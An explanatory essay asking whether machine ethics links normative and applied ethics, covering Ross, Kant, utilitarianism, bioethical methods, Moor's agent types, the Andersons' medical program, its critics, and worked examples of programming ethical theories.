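# Can machine ethics join normative ethics and applied ethics?

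## Moral theory, practical ethics and machines that decide

Machine ethics is the study and construction of machines that make moral decisions themselves. It draws on two older branches of philosophy. Normative ethics is the study of what makes actions right or wrong in general, and applied ethics is the study of particular practical problems, such as those of medicine or engineering. The founders of machine ethics expected their work to link the two branches and improve both, since a theory must be made precise before anyone can program a machine with it.

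### Theories of right action

According to act utilitarianism, the right action is the available one that will probably produce the greatest net good, counting everyone affected equally. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who gave the theory its classic form, measured good as pleasure minus displeasure and saw the method as a kind of arithmetic. The usual objection is that the action with the greatest net good can be unjust. In *Methodology*, the bioethicists DeGrazia and Millum use the example of punishing an innocent person to calm an angry mob.

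Immanuel Kant based morality on a single rule, the categorical imperative, which is that a person should act only on a policy that she could will everyone to follow. Someone who borrows money on a promise she means to break fails this test, because nobody would lend if everyone did the same. Kant also distinguished between acting from duty, which means doing the right thing because it is right, and acting merely in accordance with duty. A shopkeeper who charges fair prices only to keep his customers is acting merely in accordance with duty.

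Virtue ethicists begin with character. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Principlism in Biomedical Ethics* (2021) describes their view as holding that actions must help people form better characters or live better lives. It is hard to judge a single choice by that standard.

W. D. Ross, a British philosopher of the early twentieth century, thought that no single principle could cover all of people's obligations. He listed seven prima facie duties: fidelity to promises, reparation for wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (not doing harm) and self-improvement. Each holds unless a stronger duty overrides it in a particular case. He offered no procedure beyond intuition for resolving conflicts between them.

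This last gap bothered Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), whose *An Approach to Computing Ethics* was one of the early attempts to build a machine of this kind. They argued that if intuition settles every conflict, people can rationalise whatever they already wanted to do by calling the convenient duty the most important. They still preferred Ross's theory to utilitarianism and to Kant's theory, because they thought a single absolute principle misses how obligations conflict. They considered only theories about actions, because they thought other approaches do not clearly specify what to do in a dilemma.

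Anyone who wants to program a moral theory faces a trade-off between getting definite verdicts and being open to counterexamples. Utilitarianism and Kantian ethics are meant to be simple, with every verdict following from one principle and the facts of the case. A theory that leaves people to weigh competing principles by intuition yields fewer definite verdicts. But DeGrazia and Millum point out that a precise theory with a wide scope is easy to criticize, since critics can see exactly what follows from it and look for a case where the result is unacceptable. They warn against rejecting such a theory merely because its counterexamples are easier to find.

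### How people reach verdicts in applied ethics

Many bioethicists doubt that moral reasoning works by picking a theory and applying it, though the name "applied ethics" suggests that it does. Bioethics has the longest record of case discussion in applied ethics, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics*, most of its philosophically inclined writers have avoided high theory and used methods closer to the cases. So a machine that applied Kant's or Bentham's theory without error would still not be doing what most bioethicists do.

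The best known of these methods uses four principles. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed them in the late 1970s, in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, because disagreement between theories was producing stalemates over what to do. They wanted principles that most ethicists could accept whatever their theory:

- respect for autonomy: let patients make their own decisions about their care
- nonmaleficence: do not harm them
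- beneficence: promote their welfare
- justice: distribute the benefits and burdens of health care fairly.

Beauchamp and Childress's four principles are prima facie binding in Ross's sense, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theory and Bioethics* state that they have no fixed order of priority. The principles therefore have the same difficulty as Ross's theory, since two clinicians can accept all four and still disagree about how to treat the same patient.

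Casuistry is reasoning from settled cases to new ones. A casuist describes the new case in detail, finds a paradigm case that people are already confident about, and asks whether the differences between the two matter. Suppose everyone agrees that an adult may refuse a blood transfusion for religious reasons. The casuist then asks whether a refusal out of sudden panic is similar enough to deserve the same answer. Casuists complain that people who apply agreed principles overlook the details that real decisions depend on. DeGrazia and Millum reply that casuists generalise too, since they cannot call two cases relevantly similar without some view about which features are relevant.

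Particularists go further and hold that moral judgement does not depend on general principles. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, argues that the same feature can count differently in different cases, as when pain is bad for a patient with arthritis but good for an athlete pushing herself. DeGrazia and Millum think this view carries a heavy burden of proof, because ordinary people constantly ask for principles and offer them when they argue about morality or teach it. They add that counterexamples to some principles don't show that better ones would also fail. If Dancy is right, though, programmers face a serious problem, because no finite list of rules would capture what someone with good moral judgement does.

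In reflective equilibrium, a method that the political philosopher John Rawls made famous, a person adjusts moral principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. Knight (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, illustrates the starting point with someone who is considering the principle that lying is always wrong but judges that one particular lie would not be wrong. To resolve the conflict, that person may revise either the principle or the judgment.

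DeGrazia and Millum give a longer example of this adjustment. It starts with the principle that people act involuntarily if something external to them causes them to act. Someone who accepts a tutoring job because the pay is reasonable is plainly acting voluntarily, even though the offer of money is external and causes the action. Most people would keep that judgement and revise the principle. A good revision adds "that they do not endorse" after "something external to them", which gives a principle that can be tested on further cases. Adding "unless they want a tutoring job" is a bad revision because it only removes this counterexample and gives almost nothing new to test.

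Rawls admitted only considered judgements into the process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* gives his conditions: the person should be reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain from the answer. In the narrow version of the method, the thinker looks for principles that match these judgements with only small corrections. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred, the thinker may revise anything in light of rival principles and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics.

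DeGrazia and Millum regard the four principles and casuistry as versions of this same method that weigh principles and cases differently. They acknowledge that people who begin with very different beliefs may end with different theories, and that the method gives no independent reason to prefer one starting point. Experimental evidence also counts against relying too easily on judgements about cases. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman presented people with pairs of moral scenarios and found that the order significantly affected their judgements, although it presumably has no bearing on the right answer. This is also a problem for anyone who plans to teach a machine from human judgements.

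### The refusal case

One medical dilemma has had a large part in machine ethics because Anderson and colleagues built their system around it. A health-care professional has recommended a treatment to a competent adult patient, who refuses it. The professional cannot force the treatment and must decide whether to accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind.

*Bioethics Legal and Clinical Case Studies* states the standard position that a competent patient may refuse medical treatment, but that this principle does not entitle anyone to treatment that professionals consider harmful or useless. The carer has to work out whether the refusal is fully the patient's own decision. Anderson and colleagues set three conditions for that. The patient must understand the medical situation and the likely consequences of going without treatment. The decision must be sufficiently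 free of external constraints, such as pressure from relatives or lack of money. It must also be sufficiently free of internal constraints, such as pain, the effects of medication, or irrational fears and values that will probably change.

Two cases show how much these conditions matter. Anderson and colleagues describe a man who refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs that forbid medication. The drug would almost certainly cure an infection that will otherwise probably kill him. They conclude that the carer should accept his decision, even if he dies, because it is fully autonomous. A clinical commentary in I.M. Matters (2008) describes a woman with failing kidneys who refuses dialysis after extensive discussions, saying that she wants to live but does not believe she needs it. Her children ask the doctor whether he can force her. The commentary treats the case as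 a conflict between her autonomy and the duty to prevent an avoidable death, and notes that doctors often respond by asking psychiatrists to assess the patient's competence. Even if she passes that assessment, her reason for refusing suggests that she has not understood her condition, so the doctor has good grounds to talk to her again.

A utilitarian would compare the likely results of accepting the patient's refusal with those of trying again, for the patient and everyone else affected, and would give the refusal weight only for its effects. Another conversation takes little time or effort and might save a life, so the comparison will often favour trying again, perhaps even with the religious patient, unless he is very unlikely to change his mind and the pressure would distress him.

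To a Kantian, the patient is a rational person with ends of his own, and the carer may not treat him as a body in need of repair. The carer may give him true information and honest reasons a second time, but may not frighten him or wear him down. Once he has understood and decided, the carer should stop trying to persuade him.

A clinician using the four principles would check the patient's competence and the three conditions, estimate the harm of going untreated and the benefit of treatment, and weigh these against each other. Justice seldom matters here, since the dilemma concerns one patient. The clinician would probably accept the first patient's refusal and go back to the second. Cases in between, where a decision is only partly autonomous and the harm is moderate, are harder because the four principles do not specify how much harm justifies another attempt.

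### Ethics for machines and ethics for their users

Most writing on the ethics of technology concerns how people ought to use machines. In *Machine Ethics*, a collection of papers that helped define the field, Anderson and Anderson treat this as another domain of applied ethics, in which the machine is a tool and people alone are responsible for using it properly. They define machine ethics as giving the machine itself ethical principles, or a procedure for resolving the dilemmas it meets. They want this for the practical reason that people cannot supervise each move of an autonomous machine without losing the benefit of having it. Someone has to steer an ordinary vacuum cleaner, for example, but a robotic one runs on its own.

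They describe a demonstration video of a simple reminder robot for an elderly woman. The robot asks whether she has taken her medicine, asks to see the empty pillbox, and lectures her on the importance of taking it, while a relative watches over the internet. The ethics of using machines covers whether the relative may watch her without her agreement, while machine ethics covers how far the robot should press a competent adult about her pills. The second question is close to the refusal case, with a machine in the carer's place. Some contributors to the same collection are uncomfortable with letting machines make ethical decisions themselves.

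### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

"Ethical machine" can mean several things, and most writers classify them using a scheme from the philosopher James Moor. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, included both physical robots and software, even programs that only advise people.

An *ethical-impact agent* is anything whose actions have good or bad consequences for people, intended or not. Moor's examples are a watch that helps its owner to be on time and the robotic camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the need for enslaved boys to ride in races.

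An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Aircraft carry devices that warn pilots when the ground or another plane is too close. A cash machine must pay out the right amount, and it checks the account and often limits the day's withdrawals. These machines respond in fixed ways to situations their designers foresaw, and they contain no representation of an ethical principle. Moor calls a home computer that a virus has turned into a sender of spam an implicit unethical agent.

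An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations, decide what to do, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor uses Kant's distinction to say that such a machine acts from ethics, not merely according to it. He compares it with a chess program, which represents the position on the board, identifies the legal moves and assesses them against the goal of winning. He illustrates the idea with Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act. A robot must not harm a human being or allow one to come to harm, must obey human orders unless that breaks the first law, and must protect its own existence unless that breaks either of the other two. Moor thinks these laws are inadequate. A robot that took the first one literally might have to leave its owner and travel the world preventing harm, or obstruct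 any plan that carried some risk.

A *full ethical agent* makes ethical judgements in a wide range of situations, can often justify them, and has consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about something) and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard example.

In the refusal case, a bedside clock that reminds a patient about her tablets has an ethical impact. A dispenser that locks after the maximum dose is an implicit ethical agent. A program that weighs the patient's autonomy against the harm she faces would be an explicit one, and the nurse who reads its advice is a full ethical agent.

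Moor recommended explicit ethical agents as the proper target for research. He thought that full agents were out of reach for the time being and that settling for implicit ones meant being "content with too little". In 2007 he allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree, and that an explicit agent might only act *as if* it had general principles. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, his 2009 restatement, left out both qualifications, and scholars still disagree about what "explicit" requires. The scheme remains in use; Czyszczoń (2025) reassessed its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

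### Top-down and bottom-up design

Engineers have two basic ways to get moral decisions out of a machine. In top-down design, they write a moral theory or a set of principles into the program, and the machine derives its decisions from that. Asimov's laws are one example, and a program that applied Bentham's theory by adding up pleasures and displeasures would be another. In bottom-up design, the machine learns from examples, with no theory written in beforehand. Moor mentioned both approaches, the first as a large hand-written script for selecting and processing ethical information and the second as a neural network that acquires its ethical responses through training.

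The two routes correspond roughly to the split in applied ethics between people who start from principles and people who start from cases, and engineers can combine them. Anderson and colleagues did this with a procedure they modelled on reflective equilibrium. They fixed the duties in advance and had the machine learn from ethicists' verdicts how to resolve conflicts between those duties.

Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are neural networks that developers train first to predict what comes next in large amounts of text, and then to answer questions and follow instructions. They learn to handle moral questions mostly from examples and are in that sense bottom-up, although developers may also use written principles in the later training.

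## The claim that building ethical machines links theory and practice

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, began working on machine ethics together in the early 2000s. Their main aim was to make sure that machines treat people well, but they also expected ethicists to learn something from the work. Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, explained why to general readers in 2009. In that article and their other writings, they argue as follows:

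1. Ethicists too often develop theories without applying them to real cases, and the examples they do discuss tend to be extreme and invented.
2. A machine can follow an ethical theory only if someone has turned the theory into an exact procedure.
3. People who write such a procedure discover gaps, where no answer follows from the theory, and inconsistencies, where conflicting answers do.
4. They can then repair the theory with the help of cases on which ethicists already agree.
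5. Building ethical machines will therefore improve ethical theory and also produce principles that people can use in practice.

This argument depends mostly on the demand for an exact procedure. A philosopher can leave a vague word in a theory and trust readers to interpret it sensibly, but a programmer has to decide what the machine will do with it. The Andersons quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who told a conference in Laval, France, in 2006 that "AI makes Philosophy honest".

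The Andersons were most interested in a gap in Ross's theory of prima facie duties, which gives no principle for deciding between duties that conflict. They give the example of someone who has promised to clean the gutters on her elderly parents' house today. As she is about to leave, a friend whose car has broken down calls to ask for a lift and reminds her that she owes him a favour. Her duties to keep her promise and help her parents conflict with her duties to show gratitude and help her friend. Ross would have her rely on intuition, which is no help to a machine. Susan Anderson became interested in machine ethics largely because she thought computers might help to find the missing principle.

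Philosophers knew about this gap long before anyone tried to program Ross's theory, and the attempt only made it impossible to ignore. But the Andersons also describe how a machine could help find gaps nobody had noticed. Suppose a program represents two cases in the same way, but ethicists recommend different actions in them. According to the Andersons, either the cases differ in some morally relevant feature that the program's description leaves out, or the program measures the duties on too coarse a scale. Someone then adds the feature or refines the scale.

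Alternatively, the ethicists may have misjudged one of the cases. Reflective equilibrium involves revising verdicts as well as principles, so programmers who always change the principle to save the verdicts are applying only half of the method, and they will build the ethicists' mistakes into the machine.

James Moor and the computer scientist James Gips held a more modest version of the claim. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) describe both as hoping that we would learn about ourselves by building such a machine, whatever becomes of the machine. Gips thought that trying to implement ethical theories on a computer would show people what knowledge and assumptions those theories contain. This version is easier to defend than the Andersons' argument because a failed attempt would count in its favour. A team that cannot turn Kant's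 categorical imperative into a program may still learn where Kant relied on the reader's good sense.

### Why the Andersons started with medicine

The Andersons chose biomedical ethics for their first machine because they thought ethicists agree more in that field than in others. Doctors, nurses, insurers and hospital ethics boards had pressing problems to solve, and years of discussing particular cases led them towards a consensus on many of those problems. The Andersons also thought it helped that medicine has a goal nobody objects to, the patient's health. In business or law, the goal may be to make as much money as possible or to win a guilty client's case, and ethics only limits how people pursue that goal.

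Medicine was a sensible place to try the method, since repairing a theory requires agreed cases. The choice fits less well with the complaint that ethicists neglect real cases, because bioethicists neglect them least. Success in medicine would not show that the method works for ethicists who start with few agreed cases, the people the Andersons most wanted to help.

### Three strengths of the joining claim

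In its weakest form, the claim is that machines can apply an accepted theory to cases. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, distinguishes machine ethics from traditional normative ethics partly because machine ethicists implement moral standards in machines as well as developing them. Someone could implement a theory without changing it. To test this claim, researchers could give a program new cases from its field and compare its verdicts with those of ethicists who have not seen the program's answers. If the verdicts mostly agreed, the program would be a useful link between theory and practice, but practice would not influence the theory.

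A more ambitious version of the claim is that theory and cases correct each other through the machine. The Andersons' argument, if it works, supports this version. The evidence would have to be a particular change to a principle, or to a judgement about a case, that came from trying to build a machine and that ethicists accept on reflection for moral reasons. Simplifying a principle because the original takes too long to compute would improve the program without advancing ethics. The Andersons offer one piece of evidence of the right kind, a principle for the refusal case that their medical program learned and that they believe nobody had stated before.

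The most ambitious version of the claim is that building ethical machines will lead to a computable theory that settles practical dilemmas in general. Nobody has anything like the single procedure, fixed in advance, that would be needed to show this is realistic. It would have to give acceptable answers in medicine, business, war and family life, including on questions that now divide people.

In *Towards Moral Machines*, an interview published by Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), Susan Anderson said she believes that ethics is computable in principle. For the foreseeable future, though, she expects machines to work in particular domains, each with a limited number of relevant features and duties. She also called the gain for ethics secondary to making AI systems behave well.

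Disagreement among ethicists is the obvious obstacle to a general theory. The Andersons reply that most ethicists reject relativism, the view that ethical dilemmas have no single correct answers, and that people now agree on matters that once divided them, such as whether slavery is wrong. They hope that describing a disputed case precisely will resolve the dispute, or at least show what it is about. They also suggest keeping machines out of activities where ethicists have reached no consensus.

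Manufacturers would do well to keep machines out of ethically disputed areas, but those machines then cannot help to settle the disputes. The general theory would have to come from agreed cases alone, and these may not determine the answers to unclear ones. For example, ethicists agree that a carer should accept a fully informed refusal when little is at stake, and should try again when a confused patient is about to refuse a drug that would save her life. Many principles fit both verdicts but imply different answers for the patients in between.

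Susan Anderson has since made an exception for driverless cars. In the interview that Anderson and colleagues published, she said that she and her husband had until recently opposed letting machines operate where they would face life-and-death decisions. She now thinks driverless cars would cause fewer deaths than human drivers, and that the public might accept them if it could vote on what they should do in a crash, with each society adopting the majority's view. This may well be a reasonable policy, but it works around the lack of a general theory, since a vote settles what the cars will do without showing what they ought to do.

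### The engineering model

Critics in bioethics object to what they call the "engineering model" of their subject. In this model, an applied ethicist takes a theory from moral philosophers and the facts from doctors, and deduces what to do, much as an engineer uses mechanics to work out the load on a bridge. The critics argue that bioethicists have no theory they all accept the way engineers accept mechanics, and that no one can collect the facts first and bring in the ethics afterwards.

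Suppose the doctor of the woman who refuses dialysis accepts the principle that carers should respect autonomous refusals. Before he can apply it, he has to decide whether her refusal is autonomous. He needs to talk to her, find out what she has understood, and judge whether she is confused, frightened or quietly choosing to die. Almost all the difficulty of the case lies in making this decision, and the principle adds very little once he has made it.

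This objection seriously weakens the idea that machines link theory and practice by applying an accepted theory, since a program that did this would just be the engineering model in software. Such a program could still be useful, because people often apply their own principles inconsistently and a program would not. But whoever described the patient to the program would still have to do the hardest part of the work.

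The idea that theory and cases correct each other is easier to defend, because people who change their principles in response to cases are not following the engineering model. The Andersons took verdicts from applied ethicists and used them to shape the principle. Even so, their medical program relies on a person to estimate how autonomous the patient's refusal is and how much harm will follow. Because the program does not assess the patient, cases can correct only how it weighs the duties.

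Some machine ethicists agree with the bioethicists here. One is Adam Poulsen, who works on the design of robots for elderly care. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), he argues that normative theories such as utilitarianism are a poor way to program machine morality and do not fully capture human morality either. He thinks good care depends on decisions that carers make on the spot, within their relationship with the patient. He would have designers fix certain values and safety limits in advance and let the robot adapt to each patient within them. Such a robot might work well, but its builders would have made little use of ethical theory, and theorists might learn little from it.

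### Van Wynsberghe and Robbins against artificial moral agents

Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, ethicists of technology at Delft, examined the reasons machine ethicists give for their work and found all of them inadequate. They use "artificial moral agent" to mean a robot that reasons morally about a situation, beyond questions of safety, without direct input from a human user.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that building a machine that runs on an ethical theory teaches us nothing about human morality, because people do not reason by applying such theories. They cite work in moral psychology which suggests that irrelevant features of a situation influence people's moral behaviour, that emotion drives their judgements, and that their evolutionary past has shaped both. A machine that perfectly imitated human morality would have to combine all these factors. The two acknowledge that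 each of these findings is intensely debated.

The argument concerns how people reason, but the Andersons hoped to improve theories of how people ought to act, so it does not address their claim even if the findings are correct. Someone can learn that a principle is inconsistent without learning anything about psychology, just as a logician can find a flaw in a proof without studying how mathematicians think. Gips, whom van Wynsberghe and Robbins quote as their example, was likewise talking about the assumptions in ethical theories. If irrelevant details do sway people's judgements, that is a reason to want explicit principles to check those judgements against.

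The psychology causes more trouble for the Andersons' use of agreed cases to repair the theory, because the agreement is between human judgements. If emotion and irrelevant details influence ethicists as they influence other people, a principle that fits the ethicists' verdicts may reproduce a shared bias. The Andersons can reply that ethicists have discussed these cases for years and not merely reacted to them. This helps somewhat, but discussion among ethicists would not remove a bias they all share.

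Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject six other reasons for building artificial moral agents. They answer the claim that such machines are inevitable with the example of Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack but leaves the decision to the human operator. They would prevent harm with ordinary safety features, like the sensor that stops a lift door from closing on people. They would deal with complex and unpredictable machines by restricting where people use them, and they see a contradiction in asking the public to trust a machine while calling it unpredictable. They doubt that a robot could recognise immoral use, for instance when an elderly person asks it to fetch a fourth glass of wine. They also doubt that machines would reason better than people, because there is no uncontested standard of moral truth to judge them by, and they add that people who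 hand over their moral decisions may lose the skill of making them. They want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

### The replies

Eight machine ethicists and commentators, including the Andersons, replied in the 2019 paper that Poulsen led. They wrote their answers separately and disagreed about much, including whether anyone should use artificial moral agents in the real world, but all thought the research was worthwhile.

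The Andersons repeated that the work brings out unstated principles, exposes inconsistencies and directs attention to real dilemmas. They added that it offers ethicists a fresh point of view, because people who ask how machines should treat them are not looking for ways to keep or improve their own position in life. They compared this to Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing what place they will have in society. The comparison works for a care robot that might one day look after anyone, but less well for a machine whose owner may want it to put him first.

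Alan Winfield, a roboticist, treats machine ethics as a science and is sceptical about using ethical robots outside the laboratory. In Poulsen and colleagues, he argues that computational models provide insights that researchers cannot easily get from human subjects. He gives an example from his own experiments with a minimally ethical robot facing a balanced dilemma, which led him to conclude that it is a fallacy to think a robot can resolve such dilemmas better than a human. The Andersons, by contrast, hope that robots will behave more ethically than most people and serve as role models. Winfield also admits that his experiments are very simple and far from explaining human morality.

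The philosopher Erica Neely replied that artificial moral agents force people to confront problems they have preferred to ignore. Any driver might face an unavoidable collision and have to choose what to hit, but few drivers think about it beforehand, whereas the people who program a driverless car have to. This is a good reason to expect machine ethics to draw attention to neglected practical questions, but it does not show that building the machine helps anyone answer them, since a philosopher could have posed the same question about human drivers.

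Ben Byford, who hosts a podcast on machine ethics, accepts that human morality may be too complex to copy. He suggests that researchers could still build a subset of it, or a new morality, and find the limits of computable moral reasoning. That would vindicate Moor and Gips's modest hope. The Andersons would need more, because a new, computable morality might not be one that practitioners in any field should adopt.

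*Making Moral Machines* (Formosa and Ryan, 2020) answers van Wynsberghe and Robbins reason by reason. Formosa and Ryan say that studying psychology may be one good way to learn about morality, but that does not make it the only way, and psychologists themselves learn from computer models. They add that attempts to build moral machines will help answer whether morality can be reduced to an algorithm, which philosophers have long disagreed about. They also cite the principle that the Andersons' medical program learned. They grant that ethicists could perhaps have found such a principle without a machine, but reply that this does not mean ethicists would have found it.

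This reply has some merit. Thousands of bioethicists had thought about patients who refuse treatment, and if none of them had written down a principle like that one, the project deserves some credit for prompting someone to do it. But the reply's support for the claim that building ethical machines links theory and practice is only as strong as its examples, and Formosa and Ryan rely mainly on the Andersons' own work.

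Formosa and Ryan also respond to critics who doubt that anyone can define ethics in computational form. They answer that nobody could write down what an expert Go player knows, yet AI systems became experts at Go, so machines might similarly acquire moral skill by learning from examples. This reply makes it harder to defend the claim that building ethical machines links theory and practice, because builders who relied on learning would not need the exact procedure that was supposed to expose gaps in ethical theory. People could then have machines that make good moral decisions and still understand ethics no better than before, unless someone also extracted a principle from what the machines had learned.

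Formosa and Ryan make a stronger case that some machines need more than safety features. A robot designed only for safety might try to ensure that a patient always takes her medicine, and so ignore her right to refuse it. The robot would have to consider her autonomy as well as the harm to weigh one against the other. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins could reply that the robot should call a nurse, just as Corti leaves decisions to the operator. Formosa and Ryan accept that solution wherever a human can decide in time, and they reserve moral decisions by machines for situations where calling someone would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. So the two sides disagree less about the refusal case than their conclusions suggest, and how often a robot should decide for itself depends largely on how many nurses are available.

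### Philosophers and engineers

Part of the dispute arises because people in different disciplines use the same words differently. The boundary between moral philosophy and computer science is one of the main subjects of *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke's (2025) doctoral thesis in philosophy at Lund. The thesis includes an earlier paper of his with the phrase "interdisciplinary confusion" in its title.

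The word "agent" can mean different things to engineers and philosophers. Fabio Fossa, one of the philosophers who replied to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, quotes a standard computer science definition of an agent as, roughly, a system that senses its environment and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda. He notes that this covers thermostats as well as human beings. To an engineer, an artificial moral agent can be a program that selects among options under constraints that people consider morally important. A philosopher may instead think of someone who deserves praise or blame. In Poulsen and colleagues, Fossa argues that van Wynsberghe and Robbins's criticism works only against those who believe that artificial and human moral agents are essentially the same, and fails against those who regard the machines as morally sensitive tools.

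The word "autonomy" is even more confusing because it has at least three meanings. Misselhorn calls a machine autonomous if it operates without outside intervention, as a robotic vacuum cleaner does, whereas for Kant autonomy involves setting one's own ends. Bioethicists use the word for a patient's informed and free decision about her own care. When an autonomous robot has to respect a patient's autonomy, the two uses of the word have almost nothing in common.

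The disciplines also tend to have different standards of success. A philosopher may reject a principle because of one far-fetched counterexample, while an engineer may be satisfied with a program that handles nearly every patient well and calls a nurse for the rest. Each may find the other's reasons for judging a project irrelevant. This matters for the claim that building ethical machines links theory and practice, because the people who build the machine and the people who are supposed to learn from it may not agree on whether there is anything to learn. The philosopher Vincent Müller has even doubted that machine ethics has a consistent subject.

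Stenseke is more hopeful. He argues that a computational approach lets researchers combine insights from several disciplines, and that this enriches our understanding of morality. He also thinks that engineers should develop moral machines from the bottom up, with close attention to the human practices in which the machines will work. He is therefore closer to the critics of the engineering model than to anyone who hopes to start with a finished theory.

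### What the critics deny

Critics of machine ethics reject different parts of it, and only some of their objections bear on the claim that building ethical machines links theory and practice. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins deny that anyone needs artificial moral agents. They report that Amanda Sharkey, a robot ethicist, objects to calling such machines "ethical" and wants engineers to build safe ones. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that robots should keep serving humans and that designers should avoid making them moral agents. Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller insist that people must remain responsible for what machines do.

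Even if all of these critics are right, building ethical machines could still link theory and practice. Researchers might learn a great deal about ethics from a machine that nobody should sell, trust or blame. Winfield holds a similar position, since he builds ethical robots to study them but doubts that using them is wise.

Objections to putting ethics into a program at all are more threatening. In the 2021 interview with the Andersons, the interviewers name the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy as one of those who think creating a literally ethical machine is practically impossible. According to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, the philosopher Ryan Tonkens argues that the project is moot because people will never agree on which ethical theory to program. This is a strong objection to a general theory that settles every dilemma, but a weaker one to work in a single field. As Formosa and Ryan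 point out, there is broad though not universal agreement on the principles of bioethics and the rules of war, and every plausible theory forbids killing people for fun.

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, goes further and argues that the project of building ethics into machines rests on a flawed understanding of ethics. If he is right, agreement among ethicists would not help, because programmers could correct their procedure case by case, with advice from every bioethicist in the world, and it would still be a procedure for something other than ethics. Moor's modest hope might survive even then, because people could learn from the failure what a procedure leaves out.

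## Turning a moral theory into a procedure a machine can run

Utilitarianism is the easiest theory to program, because Bentham already described it as a kind of arithmetic. The Andersons wrote a program called Jeremy, after Bentham, to do this arithmetic. According to *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (Rautenbach and Keet, 2020), the user enters the available actions and, for each one, roughly how much pleasure each person will get and how likely this is. Jeremy then picks the action with the greatest net pleasure.

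### Adding up pleasure and displeasure

The Andersons' formula for each action is:

total net pleasure = the sum, over everyone affected, of intensity × duration × probability

Intensity runs from −2 (great displeasure) to +2 (great pleasure), and duration can be measured in days. Suppose a patient has refused a course of tablets, and the carer must either accept the refusal or try again. The numbers in this example are invented and, for simplicity, only the patient's feelings count.

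| Action | Effect on the patient | Intensity | Days | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal | Illness | −2 | 10 | 0.6 | −12 |
| Accept the refusal | Relief at being left alone | +1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Try again | Annoyance | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Try again | Illness | −2 | 10 | 0.3 | −6 |

Accepting the refusal scores −11 and trying again scores −7, so the carer should try again. If the patient stays annoyed for six days instead of one, trying again scores −12 and the carer should accept the refusal. The result is just as sensitive to the other estimates. If a second conversation lowered the risk of illness only to 0.5, the two actions would tie.

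Utilitarianism doesn't supply these numbers. Some are facts a machine would have trouble obtaining, such as how long the illness will last. Others are partly value judgements, such as whether a day of annoyance is half as bad as a day of illness. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) point out that measures of well-being exist, including the quality-adjusted life year that health economists use, but that different measures can give different answers. They also note that adding up people's scores may be wrong even when each score is correct.

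Death causes a bigger problem. Suppose the man who refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs would lose ten years of mild pleasure by dying, or 3,650 points. If another conversation would reduce his risk of dying by one percentage point, it is worth 36.5 points, which outweighs a month of daily annoyance. A carer following the formula would therefore keep returning to his bedside, although Anderson and colleagues concluded that she should accept his decision. The arithmetic is correct, but the formula counts a patient's autonomy only through its effects on how people feel.

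The Andersons accept this kind of criticism and regard utilitarianism only as a good place to start. They still think a machine could follow it at least as well as people do, because it would calculate correctly and impartially and could prompt users to consider actions they had overlooked. Philosophers had made the same criticism long before anyone wrote Jeremy, so the program only makes a known problem more vivid.

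### Testing a maxim with default logic

Kant's theory looks harder to program. His test requires imagining a world in which everyone acts on the same policy, or maxim, and asking whether the policy would still make sense. In 2006 the philosopher Thomas Powers considered how a machine might do this with default logic, a formal system for drawing conclusions that hold unless there is evidence to the contrary. The test would go roughly like this:

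1. Write the maxim in a standard form: in circumstances C, do A in order to achieve P.
2. Replace the individual with everyone who is in those circumstances.
3. Add general knowledge about how people behave.
4. Look for a contradiction. If A could no longer achieve P in such a world, forbid the maxim.

A carer might be tempted to exaggerate the danger so that a patient will accept treatment. The statement that all carers exaggerate to change patients' minds leads to a contradiction only when we add facts about trust. Patients normally believe carers, but not if they know that carers exaggerate.

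Ordinary logic handles such facts badly, because a single distrusted carer would refute the statement that patients believe carers. With a default rule, the machine can instead conclude that patients will believe a carer unless something suggests that she is unreliable. Once the machine assumes that all carers exaggerate, this rule no longer applies. The machine then uses another rule, that people discount what known exaggerators tell them, to conclude that exaggerating will not change anyone's mind. It therefore forbids the maxim. It would allow the carer to repeat true information to the patient, because patients would go on believing carers who did that.

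The result depends on the maxim's wording. A carer could propose to exaggerate only to kidney patients born on 29 February. These patients are so few that trust in carers would survive, so the maxim would pass. Kant's readers can see that the date of birth is irrelevant, but a machine needs a rule about which details may go into a maxim, and Kant gives no exact one. Moor and Gips hoped that machine ethics would teach lessons like this.

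The default rules can also conflict. One might be that patients believe their carers, and another that frightened people refuse to believe bad news. These rules support opposite conclusions about whether a frightened patient will believe bad news from a carer, and default logic alone gives no reason to prefer either. Rautenbach and Keet also note that a faithful Kantian program would need a lot of computing, because it has to construct and assess an imaginary world for each maxim.

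### Proving that an action is permitted

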